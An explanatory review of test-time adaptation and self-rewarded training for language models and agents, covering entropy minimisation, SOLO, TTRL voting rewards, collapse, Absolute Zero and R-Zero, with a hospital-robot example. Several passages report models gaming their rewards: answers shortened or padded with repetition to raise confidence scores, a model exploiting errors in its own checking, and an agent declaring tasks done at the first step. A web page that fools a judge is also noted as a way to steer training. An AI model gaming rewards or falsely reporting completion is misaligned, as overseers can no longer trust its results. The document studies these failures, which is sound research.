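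One recent approach restricts what the updates can change. *The Golden Subspace* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the feature-extracting network frozen and only stretches or shrinks its features along the 64 directions that most affect the choice of class. When every adjustment is zero, the features are the original ones. This design limits drift, but the method still picks the directions using images on which the network is confident, so confident mistakes can still mislead it.

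### When the meaning has changed

Whether these methods suit the hospital robot depends on how the two hospitals differ. Statisticians write p(x) for how often each input x occurs and p(y|x) for the chance that the right answer is y given that input. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Dim corridors, a new camera, a scratched lens and a differently coloured floor are all covariate shifts, since the correct label for a door is still "door" in poor light. Test-time adaptation was designed for such cases, and Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to them.

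In a concept shift, the input looks the same but the right answer changes. Suppose that in a robot's old hospital a yellow wristband marks patients at risk of falling, while in its new hospital it marks patients who must not drink. The camera image of the wristband is clear, and the network gives "risk of falling" a probability of 0.99. The entropy is already close to zero, so the update only raises that probability slightly. No loss computed from the image and the network's own output can reveal the new rule, because neither contains it.

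Two other changes cause less obvious problems. If the new hospital has far more wheelchairs, the batch statistics shift because the contents of the pictures have changed, and normalisation removes some real information. If the hospital uses a type of bed lift that was absent from the training data, the network has to divide its probability among the classes it knows, all of which are wrong. Lowering the entropy then concentrates the probability on one of them.

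An engineer could reasonably let the robot adapt its vision to the lighting, with regular resets, and let the hospital's staff define what wristbands and door signs mean.

### Agents that meet an unfamiliar website

Software agents have the same two problems in a form that is easier to study. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights on a website it has never seen. The agent expects a button labelled "Search", but this site calls it "Go", which is a mismatch of format. Pressing "Go" then opens a calendar where the agent expected a list of flights, so the agent is also wrong about what its actions do. The paper proposes a separate remedy for each problem.

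For the format, they add one vector δ to the language model's last internal representations H, just before the model turns them into scores for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If W is the matrix that produces the scores, then

scores = (H + δ)Wᵀ

On each turn, the computer takes one gradient step on δ so that the model better predicts the text it has been given, including the task and the contents of the page. This is self-supervised prediction, not entropy minimisation, because the page supplies the targets. The computer resets δ to zero at the start of each task, so errors can't build up across tasks.

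Multiplying out the formula gives HWᵀ + δWᵀ. The second term is the same at every position in the text, so at any given turn δ can make "Go" more likely everywhere, but it can't teach the model when to press it. The gains were therefore small. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, improved from 17% to 18% success on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on privately hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. On simulated customer service for an airline, its success rate rose from 21.6% to 25.2%, averaged over five runs of 50 tasks. The update adds only about 3% to the response time.

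The second remedy is to have the agent explore a site before any user arrives. A language model invents ten characters with different aims, such as a first-time visitor who wants to know what happens if she searches without choosing a date. The agent acts out each character for up to 30 steps and writes a short rule after each action about what it did. Another model deletes the trivial and repeated rules. The agent reads the remaining rules whenever it works on that site, and its weights don't change. The exploration is done once per site and uses about 7 million tokens for a WebArena site.

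With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, exploration raised the success rate on tasks that span several websites from 2% to 23%. Chen and colleagues report this result in their abstract, but there are only 48 such tasks, so the rise is from one success to eleven. The much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 12% on the same tasks with or without exploration, which suggests that something unusual was lowering GPT-4.1's score without exploration. GPT-4.1 also improved on the forum, from 29% to 42%, and on the map, from 28% to 31%, but it got worse on the other three sites by three or four points each. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model learns little from rules about an ordinary shop, and that the longer text may hinder it.

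They report an overall rise for GPT-4.1 from 30% to 35%. If we weight each site's results by its number of tasks, however, we get about 33.8% before and 34.6% after, which is hardly a gain. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini matches the reported rise from 12% to 18%, so that result is better evidence that exploring helps. The 18% also beats the 13.5% that GPT-4o mini achieved with a specially trained world model. GPT-4o mini did about as well when it did its own exploring (19%) as when GPT-4.1 explored for it. With the Qwen model, combining exploration with the vector δ worked slightly better than exploration alone on WebArena and slightly worse on a test of calling software functions.

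Exploration can reveal the kind of change that entropy minimization can't, because the agent sees the actual result of an action, such as a calendar opening when it presses "Go". However, exploration shows only what actions do, and the agent must be free to try them. It can do so on a copy of a shop, where test orders have no real consequences.

### One attempt and no answers

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that get no such practice. They use graphical interfaces on behalf of a real person, reading the screen and then clicking and typing. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the agent gets one attempt at each task, in the order they arrive. It receives no reward, correction or feedback from the user.

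They first tried entropy minimisation in this setting with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. It made no clear difference on tasks from WebArena. On VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark that relies more on images, the unadapted agent succeeded about 61 times in 411 attempts, while the adapted one succeeded only 23, 36 and 34 times in three runs. The entropy of the adapted agent's responses had fallen to roughly an eighth of its starting value. The agent had become highly confident and had largely stopped acting. In the last third of one run, it ended 117 of 137 tasks at the first step, by giving an answer or declaring the job done. A similar risk arises when confidence is used as a reward for language models.

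SOLO takes its signal from other models that read the record of each attempt. The first model judges from the instruction, the screens and the actions whether the agent completed the task. If it decides that the agent failed, a second model looks for a smaller task that the first few steps did complete. For example, a failed attempt to buy the cheapest kettle might still be a good example of "show the kettles in order of price". A third model checks the screenshot to confirm that the smaller task was completed before SOLO accepts it.

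Accepted attempts go into a window that holds the latest four. Each new attempt triggers one gradient step on a small add-on to the network, about 0.2% of its size, as long as the window contains at least one attempt that the judge rated a full success. The training target at each position is the model's own probabilities for the four most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. If only the top two were kept, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become targets of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The target excludes the least likely token but keeps the two-to-one ratio between the others, which entropy minimisation would have widened.

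Wang and colleagues ran each agent through the same tasks three times, in a different order each time, and counted every attempt. They compared SOLO with the frozen agent and with two methods that store written or recorded experience without changing the weights. The figures are average success rates over the three runs, in percent.

| Tasks and agent | Frozen | AWM-online (memory) | DMS (memory) | SOLO |
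|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, UI-TARS-7B | 20.8 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 25.8 |
| WebArena, Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| VisualWebArena, UI-TARS-7B | 16.7 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| VisualWebArena, Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.8 | 14.7 | 15.7 | 20.9 |
| MobileWorld (phone apps), UI-TARS-7B | 6.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| MobileWorld (phone apps), Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 13.3 |

The gains of three to six points are modest but consistent. They come from small agents that fail at most of their tasks, and it is unclear whether a much stronger agent would gain as much. The phone results are weak evidence because they cover only 40 different tasks. Without the rescued parts of failed attempts, SOLO kept only about a third of its advantage on the two web benchmarks.

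The judge largely takes the place of a reward, and it was often wrong. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge, the benchmark's own check confirmed 66% of the successes that the judge accepted on WebArena, and only 51% on VisualWebArena. Using gpt-5, a more precise judge, did not produce a better agent. Wang and colleagues think an attempt that looks successful still contains useful steps, even if the last one went wrong. That is plausible for web pages, where most of the steps consist of finding the right place. But useful earlier steps would not make up for a harmful last one, such as a robot handing water to a patient who is about to have an operation.

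SOLO can drift too. In a version that copied the agent's exact actions, three quarters of the WebArena attempts in the final round ran until they hit the step limit. The full version held up better, but with Qwen3-VL-8B its attempts also grew two or three steps longer, and no one has tested it beyond three rounds. A web page that fools the judge can also influence the agent's training, and the team recommends studying such pages before using the method outside a sandbox. As with RDumb, drift is easy to undo, because setting the add-on to zero restores the original agent exactly. The team did not test how an agent without labels could tell when to do this.

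## Using the model's own agreement as a reward

A language model can attempt the same problem many times, and its attempts often disagree. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, treats the most common answer as correct and trains the model to give it more often. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed the method and tested it mainly on mathematics problems, without using the correct answers in training.

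Suppose the hospital robot's language model has to work out how many patients on a ward should get water before breakfast. The ward has 24 patients. Six must not drink before an operation and two more must not have extra fluids, so the right answer is 16. TTRL would handle the question like this:

1. Sample 64 attempts from the model.
2. Extract the final answer from each attempt with a small program.
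3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label, an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
5. Pick 32 of the attempts and take a training step that makes the rewarded ones more likely.
6. Repeat with the changed model, which votes again.

The training step uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt j has reward rⱼ, its advantage is

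Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If 8 of the 32 attempts match the pseudo-label, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the matching attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The training step then makes the matching attempts more likely and the others less likely. Once all the attempts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question no longer contributes to the update.

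Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions of one benchmark at a time, then tested it on the same questions. AIME 2024 and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The figures are the percentages of correct attempts before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
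| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

People often quote the first result as a gain of 211%. A conference poster by Zuo and colleagues gives a gain of 159% on AIME 2024, from 16.7 to 43.3. Those scores correspond to 5 and 13 correct answers out of 30, which suggests one answer per problem, whereas the scores in the table are averages over 16 attempts. The final scores are close, and most of the difference between the percentages comes from the low starting scores.

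The trained models also did better than a vote among the original model's attempts. On AMC, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged more than 20 points higher on single attempts than the original model scored by voting. On MATH-500, the 7B model improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the real answers.

Some of this gain probably doesn't reflect better mathematical ability. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which would be strange if its mathematical ability were the main limit. Its attempts at the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct, so the model had apparently learned to finish and state an answer. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

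Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can work when the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the 7B model's pseudo-label was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's answers varied so much that most wrong answers also differed from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly received 0. But whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every rewarded attempt is wrong and every correct attempt gets 0. Any improvement on such a problem has to come from what the model learns on other problems, or from a later vote that picks the correct answer.

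### Rewards from confidence

A confidence reward needs no vote, only the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. He and colleagues compare several of these rewards. For an attempt of n tokens, where πₜ is the model's probability distribution at position t and yₜ is the token it wrote there, they include:

- probability: the product of all the πₜ(yₜ)
- average log-probability: (1/n) Σₜ ln πₜ(yₜ)
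- negative entropy: −(1/n) Σₜ H(πₜ), with H as in test-time adaptation
- self-certainty: (1/n) Σₜ KL(U‖πₜ), where U gives every token the same probability and KL measures how far one distribution is from another

All four rewards increase when the model puts more probability on particular tokens. But they favor different kinds of text, and these differences matter once training has run for a while.

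### What an update does to the odds

He and colleagues derive the effect of the voting reward from a standard training objective. The new model should earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the old one:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

The number β is the price of change. With a large β the model stays close to where it was, and with a small β it chases the reward. The best possible solution multiplies the old probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Because r is 1 for attempts that match the majority and 0 for the rest, the majority attempts gain a factor of e^(1/β) over all the others. If p is the majority answer's share, a full update therefore changes its odds by

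p/(1 − p) → e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Suppose the robot's model answers 18 in 40% of its attempts because it doesn't account for the two patients on restricted fluids. It gives the right answer, 16, in 35% of attempts, and the remaining 25% are scattered among other answers. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so the odds of 18 rise from 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 to 1.81, then 4.93, then 13.4.

| Full updates | 18 (wrong) | 16 (right) | Other answers |
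|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the shares of 16 and 18 were swapped, the right answer's share would rise from 0.40 to 0.93 by the same arithmetic. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 in both cases, so you can't tell from the reward which case the robot is in. Researchers call this sharpening, because it makes the model more certain of the answers it already preferred.

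Real training takes one gradient step at a time and makes only part of the full update. The penalty does little to slow training. TTRL sets the penalty weight β to 0.001, according to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026). At that value, a full update would multiply the odds by e^1000.

He and colleagues turn the arithmetic into a theorem that assumes the same answer wins every vote and every update raises that answer's share. The share then approaches 1. With full updates, the total probability of the other answers is multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each time. With partial updates, the share could rise ever more slowly and level off at, say, 0.6 without violating the second assumption, so the theorem also requires the updates to stay reasonably effective. They report experiments that support both assumptions.

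The first assumption is doubtful when the vote is close. If the model answers 18 in 40% of attempts and 16 in 35%, 16 still beats 18 in about 44% of votes with eight attempts each, with ties settled by a coin toss. Even with 64 attempts, 16 wins nearly a third of the votes. Each vote that 16 wins pushes the model towards the right answer.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how such contests end. In the simplest version of their model, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up's chance of winning is roughly

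P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > g / (σ√η))

Here Z is a standard normal random number, g is the initial gap ln(p₁/p₂), η is the effective step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. For the water question, g is ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13. Larger steps make the outcome depend more on chance. In one simulated question with ten options and two close leaders, the option that started second won 30% of the runs.

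Luck affects which answer wins only early in training. When Hwang and colleagues trained language models on multiple-choice questions, they considered a question decided once one answer reached 95%. In the groups of questions they kept training on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer. In a real network, the scores of a question's possible answers all depend on the same weights, so an update that lowers a trailing answer's score can also lower a leading answer's score and change which answer wins.

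So training on the water question is more likely to settle on 18 than on the right answer, though the right answer has a real chance. This is only partly good news for a hospital, because two identical robots could train on the same question with different random samples and become equally certain of different answers.

### Early gains and later collapse

The theorem concerns a single question. To see what happens across many, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At first, training on votes did as well as training on the known answers, and sometimes better. The two runs later diverged. As the model trained on votes agreed with itself more, its rewards matched the correct answers less often and its test scores fell.

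Researchers tried to prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature (how random the attempts are), the batch size, the penalty for change and the number of attempts, across five kinds of reward. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with the voting and self-certainty rewards. Training on the probability reward made answers too short, because this reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and longer answers therefore tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, however good its reasoning is.

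The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition. For example, the average log-probability of the ten-token answer is −0.105. If the model adds 90 repeated tokens that it predicts with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.020, so the reward increases even though the added text contains nothing useful.

He and colleagues call the eventual collapse "inevitable", which is a stronger claim than their results support. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that had already learned from worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the same training. The related base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell to nearly zero by step 200, and the base version of Llama 3.1-8B failed by step 40. The starting model matters a great deal, though the DeepSeek model might also have collapsed in a longer run.

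Results on individual problems support the sharpening account. The team took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one, using the average log-probability as the reward. After each round, they checked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Only three of the 25 answers changed in correctness, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already had.

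### Why fewer problems are safer

Training was much more stable on small sets of problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more did not. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, and training never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. Training directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also raised the scores without a later fall.

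In 600 steps, the model sees each problem 600 times in the set of 32 and only about 38 times in the set of 512, yet training on the smaller set did less damage. The team attributes this to the model's ability to become certain about 32 answers through small, local changes to its weights. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model's output about twice as far from the original as training on 32 did.

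They also built a set of 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet scores on the separate competition problems went up. Learning to be decisive, even from wrong answers, seems to help on problems where the model already leans towards the right answer. The benchmark gains are therefore real but hard to rely on. A robot could get better at most of its calculations while becoming certain of the wrong number of cups for one ward.

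Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact account of why size matters. In his model each problem i has two possible answers, and its preference between them is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The number uᵢ belongs to that problem alone. The number v belongs to all of them, and λ sets how strongly it affects each. In a language model, v could be a general liking for short answers or for a particular number. With N problems, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v collects the signal from every problem. A larger set therefore gives the shared preference more time to grow before the individual problems settle. If it grows enough, it drags all the problems to the same answer. Ding estimates that this happens above a critical number of problems:

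N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

In this formula, δ is the small random imbalance that starts the drift, a is how strongly the problems lean at the start, and F is the average push towards the leading answer. For votes among three attempts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the leading answer's probability, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and leading answers that start at 62%, the critical number was about 536. Doubling λ cuts that number to roughly a quarter. If the leading answers start above 79%, the model predicts no collapse for any number of problems.

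Ding then trained a small network to judge which half of a six-digit input has the larger sum. The network never collapsed when he designed it so that no weight could push all answers the same way, but it did when he put such a weight back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a network that small. Measurements made before training ranked the runs fairly well by risk of collapse, but they correctly predicted whether a given run would collapse only 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse.

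The safe case is a short, fixed list of questions, but a robot on a ward faces new patients and new questions every day. Zuo and colleagues list learning from such a growing stream of questions as future work.

### Using collapse to compare models

He and colleagues use the timing of this failure to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on known answers. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which fewer than 1% of a model's self-made rewards are correct. A model that collapses later presumably started with confidence that was a better guide to correctness. In seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, a later collapse was associated with larger gains. The measure predicted these gains better than the usual shortcut, which compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in 256.

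The test also takes fairly little compute. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models failed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The team estimates that this took 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven on known answers.

Seven models is a small sample, and the numbers fall into two clusters, so the measure may mostly separate weak candidates from strong ones. The team says that the test needs no correct answers, but they define the collapse step by comparing the self-made rewards with the true ones, so measuring it requires labels even though the training does not. An engineer with a few hundred solved problems could use the test to choose a base model for the robot, but a hospital could not use it to decide when to stop a robot that is already learning from its own votes.

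### Proposed remedies

The simplest idea is to collect more votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show when this can work by separating two kinds of error. Sometimes the model's most probable answer is right, but another answer happens to win the vote in a small sample. More attempts fix that. But if the most probable answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote among five attempts picks the wrong answer in 68% of cases, rising to 85% with 25 attempts and about 98% with 101.

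It is impossible to tell from a model's votes which kind of error is present, so Wang and colleagues address only sampling error. Their method updates the model more cautiously when its attempts at a question are divided, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. On the water question, it would slow the drift towards 18 because the vote is close. It would offer little protection if 90% of the attempts gave 18.

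*Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, changes how the pseudo-label is chosen. Its self-reflective version of TTRL groups the attempts by answer and takes one from each group. The model summarises these attempts and picks the most plausible, so it can choose a minority answer. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points more than with ordinary TTRL, though that margin amounts to fewer than three of the test's 30 problems.

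This remedy addresses the wrong majority if the model is better at recognising a good solution than at producing one. That is plausible for the water question, since a reviewer that sees 16 and 18 side by side has a reason to look for the two missing patients. But the reviewer has the same weights as the solver, so if the model doesn't know what "restricted fluids" means, it will probably approve its own answer of 18.

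Other teams have tried to prevent collapse without changing much about how the answer is chosen. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) averages two rewards, one for agreement and one for self-certainty, after rescaling each within a group of seven attempts so that neither dominates. It also uses a method called KL-Cov to restrain the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of variety. After 340 steps, models trained on a single reward had fallen to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the combined method kept about 89% of its best score.

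The brake seems essential, because without it the combined rewards also degenerated at around step 240. The test was also short. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, although the two teams used different batch sizes and data. Joarder and colleagues' two rewards also come from the same model, so if it gives the answer 18 fluently and often, both rewards favour 18.

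A third approach rewards variety by adding a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang study a bonus of c · ln(G/N), where G is the number of attempts in the group, N is how many of them gave the same answer, and c sets the size of the bonus. If seven of eight attempts agree, each of the seven receives 1 + c · ln(8/7), and the eighth receives c · ln 8. The eighth receives more if c · ln 7 is greater than 1, which means c above about 0.51. In that case, training stops pushing the probability of the last minority answers towards zero.

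Engineers have to add the bonus before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, or else make c nearly three times as large. Experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B agreed with the theory: the critical value of c lay between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus was added before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it was added after.

Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their model of a single question, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. On the water question, 16 would survive as a possible answer but 18 would stay ahead. This limitation showed in the experiments, which used 128 problems chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% for TTRL alone. But a single attempt was right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% for TTRL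 alone and 35.4% before any training.

Ding tested a different kind of bonus, which rewards variety across the whole batch of problems. It stopped his small network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled into another pattern unrelated to the task.

Keeping the right answer among the attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model to score the steps of each solution and choose the best of 32 attempts. This method reached 52.6% with the model trained by TTRL, 56.9% with the one trained with the bonus, and 60.3% with the original model, before any of this training.

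## Using checkable outcomes and self-set tasks

The most reliable way to identify a right answer is to test it, and testing an answer is often much easier than finding one. Suppose the hospital robot needs a program that orders ten deliveries so that each meets its deadline. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and few may meet every deadline. To check one order, a computer only has to add up the travel times and compare each arrival time with its deadline.

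Delivering a cup of water is similar. The robot has to work out how to grip the cup, how fast to turn and where to let go, which takes hundreds of small motor commands, but a single photograph of the bedside table is usually enough to check whether the cup arrived upright. He and colleagues give a more extreme example from mathematics, where a proof may take years to find but the proof-checking program Lean can verify it in seconds.

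Not every task is easier to judge once it is done. For example, deciding whether a patient should have had the water is about as hard after it is delivered as before.

### Correcting a confident mistake

In the question about water before breakfast, the right answer was 16 cups and the tempting wrong answer was 18. Suppose the robot's model now answers 18 in 90% of its attempts and 16 in 5%. If the reward comes from a vote, one full update with β = 1 raises the share of attempts that answer 18 to 96%.

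Now suppose a program checks each answer against the ward's diet records and gives a reward of 1 only if it matches. The update rule is the same, but each update now multiplies the odds of 16 by 2.72, so its share rises from 5% to 13%, then 28%, 51% and 74%. The model's confidence in 18 slows the correction but doesn't prevent it.

The check can only reward an answer that the model gives. If the correct answer, 16, turns up in 5% of attempts, 96% of batches of 64 attempts will contain it. If it turns up once in a thousand attempts, only 6% of batches will contain it, and in the rest every attempt gets the same reward of zero. Tasks that are far too hard therefore teach the model very little, and so do tasks that it always gets right. Several recent methods have a model write its own tasks, partly to keep the difficulty between these extremes.

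### Absolute Zero and its programming puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one language model both to set programming puzzles and to solve them. Each round works like this:

1. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. It sees some of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.
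3. As the solver, the same model has to supply a missing piece of the puzzle.
4. Python checks the answer, and the solver gets a reward of 1 if it is right.
5. The proposer gets a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded, and a training step updates the model in both roles.

For example, a program might double a number and add 3. The solver may have to predict the output for 5, which is 13, or find an input that gives 13. In a third type of puzzle, it sees some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

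If s is the solver's average success rate, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

This formula gives the most reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues say that it gives the most to tasks of moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved four times in eight earns 0.5.

The team tested the models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks that played no part in training. The figures are average scores in percent.

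| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

Oddly, the Qwen models improved most at mathematics even though they had practised only on code. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish and state an answer, as with the voting method. Qwen's own instruction-trained 7B model scores 37.0 on the same mathematics tests, not far below the 39.1 in the table.

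According to its abstract, Absolute Zero beats models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen examples. Its 7B coder model averaged 50.4 across both subjects, 1.8 points more than the best of those rivals, but that rival started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the same general-purpose model, Absolute Zero averaged about 46.8 to the rival's 48.6, which is still impressive because it didn't use the rival's 57,000 problems.

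### R-Zero, where a vote replaces the check

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a similar loop for mathematics questions, but nothing outside the model marks the answers. They make two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger writes a question, the Solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of attempts that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

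r = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

Ignoring the penalty, the two proposers earn these rewards:

| Successful attempts out of ten | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
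| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero counts an attempt as successful if Python confirms it, whereas R-Zero counts it as successful if it matches the majority answer. The difference matters most when the model is confidently wrong. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, R-Zero drops the question as too easy, while Absolute Zero marks all ten wrong. Absolute Zero also compares each reward with the average for all puzzles of that type, so training can make a wrong answer less likely even if no attempt at that puzzle succeeded.

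R-Zero can also give badly written questions a high reward. "How many patients need water?" doesn't say which ward it means, so the Solver's answers might split evenly between two wards, earning the question the full reward of 1. Huang and colleagues say their filter often catches ambiguous questions because agreement on them is very low, but it would keep this one. A follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), calls R-Zero "ungrounded" and gives the Challenger some human-written examples to work from.

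On seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.9%, compared with 46.4% for Absolute Zero. With the 8B model, R-Zero scored 53.7% and Absolute Zero 52.7%. R-Zero trained on mathematics, the subject of the tests, while Absolute Zero trained on programming, so these results aren't evidence that votes are better than checks. Training the Challenger to write suitable questions clearly helped, since the 4B model reached only 45.0% when the Challenger was untrained.

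The votes became less reliable as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model such as GPT-4. In a separate analysis over four rounds, the 4B model's mathematics score peaked at 49.1% in the third round and then fell to 46.5%. The smaller models peaked earlier. All of them stayed well above their starting scores, but a curriculum whose labels become less accurate as its questions get harder is unlikely to keep working for long.

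### When the model does the checking

If a task has no Python interpreter to check answers, the model might check them itself. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 19, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9. Four numbers can be combined in thousands of ways, but checking a solution takes only three operations.

One study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. On 1,000 other puzzles, both models did better with this method than with a reward for confident wording. Agreement between the verdicts and the true results dropped around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting mistakes in its own checking. Agreement then recovered and settled above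 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the model uses the same weights to write and judge the solution, so it isn't an external check in the sense used here. The method works to the extent that the model is better at checking arithmetic than at searching for a solution. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and rose from just over 60% to over 80%. These results come from one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so they are weak evidence for tasks that also depend on knowing a ward's rules.

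### Practising on unfamiliar software

Most computer tasks are harder to check than a puzzle. An agent may take twenty steps to sort a spreadsheet, and a program then has to determine from the result whether the agent did it correctly. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACuRL, a method for agents that learn software by using it.

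The agent first explores the program by clicking on whatever it finds. It also looks through documents, slides or emails collected from the web, without changing them. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reads the records of this exploration and writes 256 tasks, such as changing the name of a slide. The agent attempts each task eight times to measure how hard it is. If the agent succeeds in more than 70% of attempts, GPT-5 replaces the task with a harder one. If it succeeds in fewer than 30%, GPT-5 writes a simpler task that practises one of the skills involved. Otherwise, GPT-5 writes a different task of similar difficulty.

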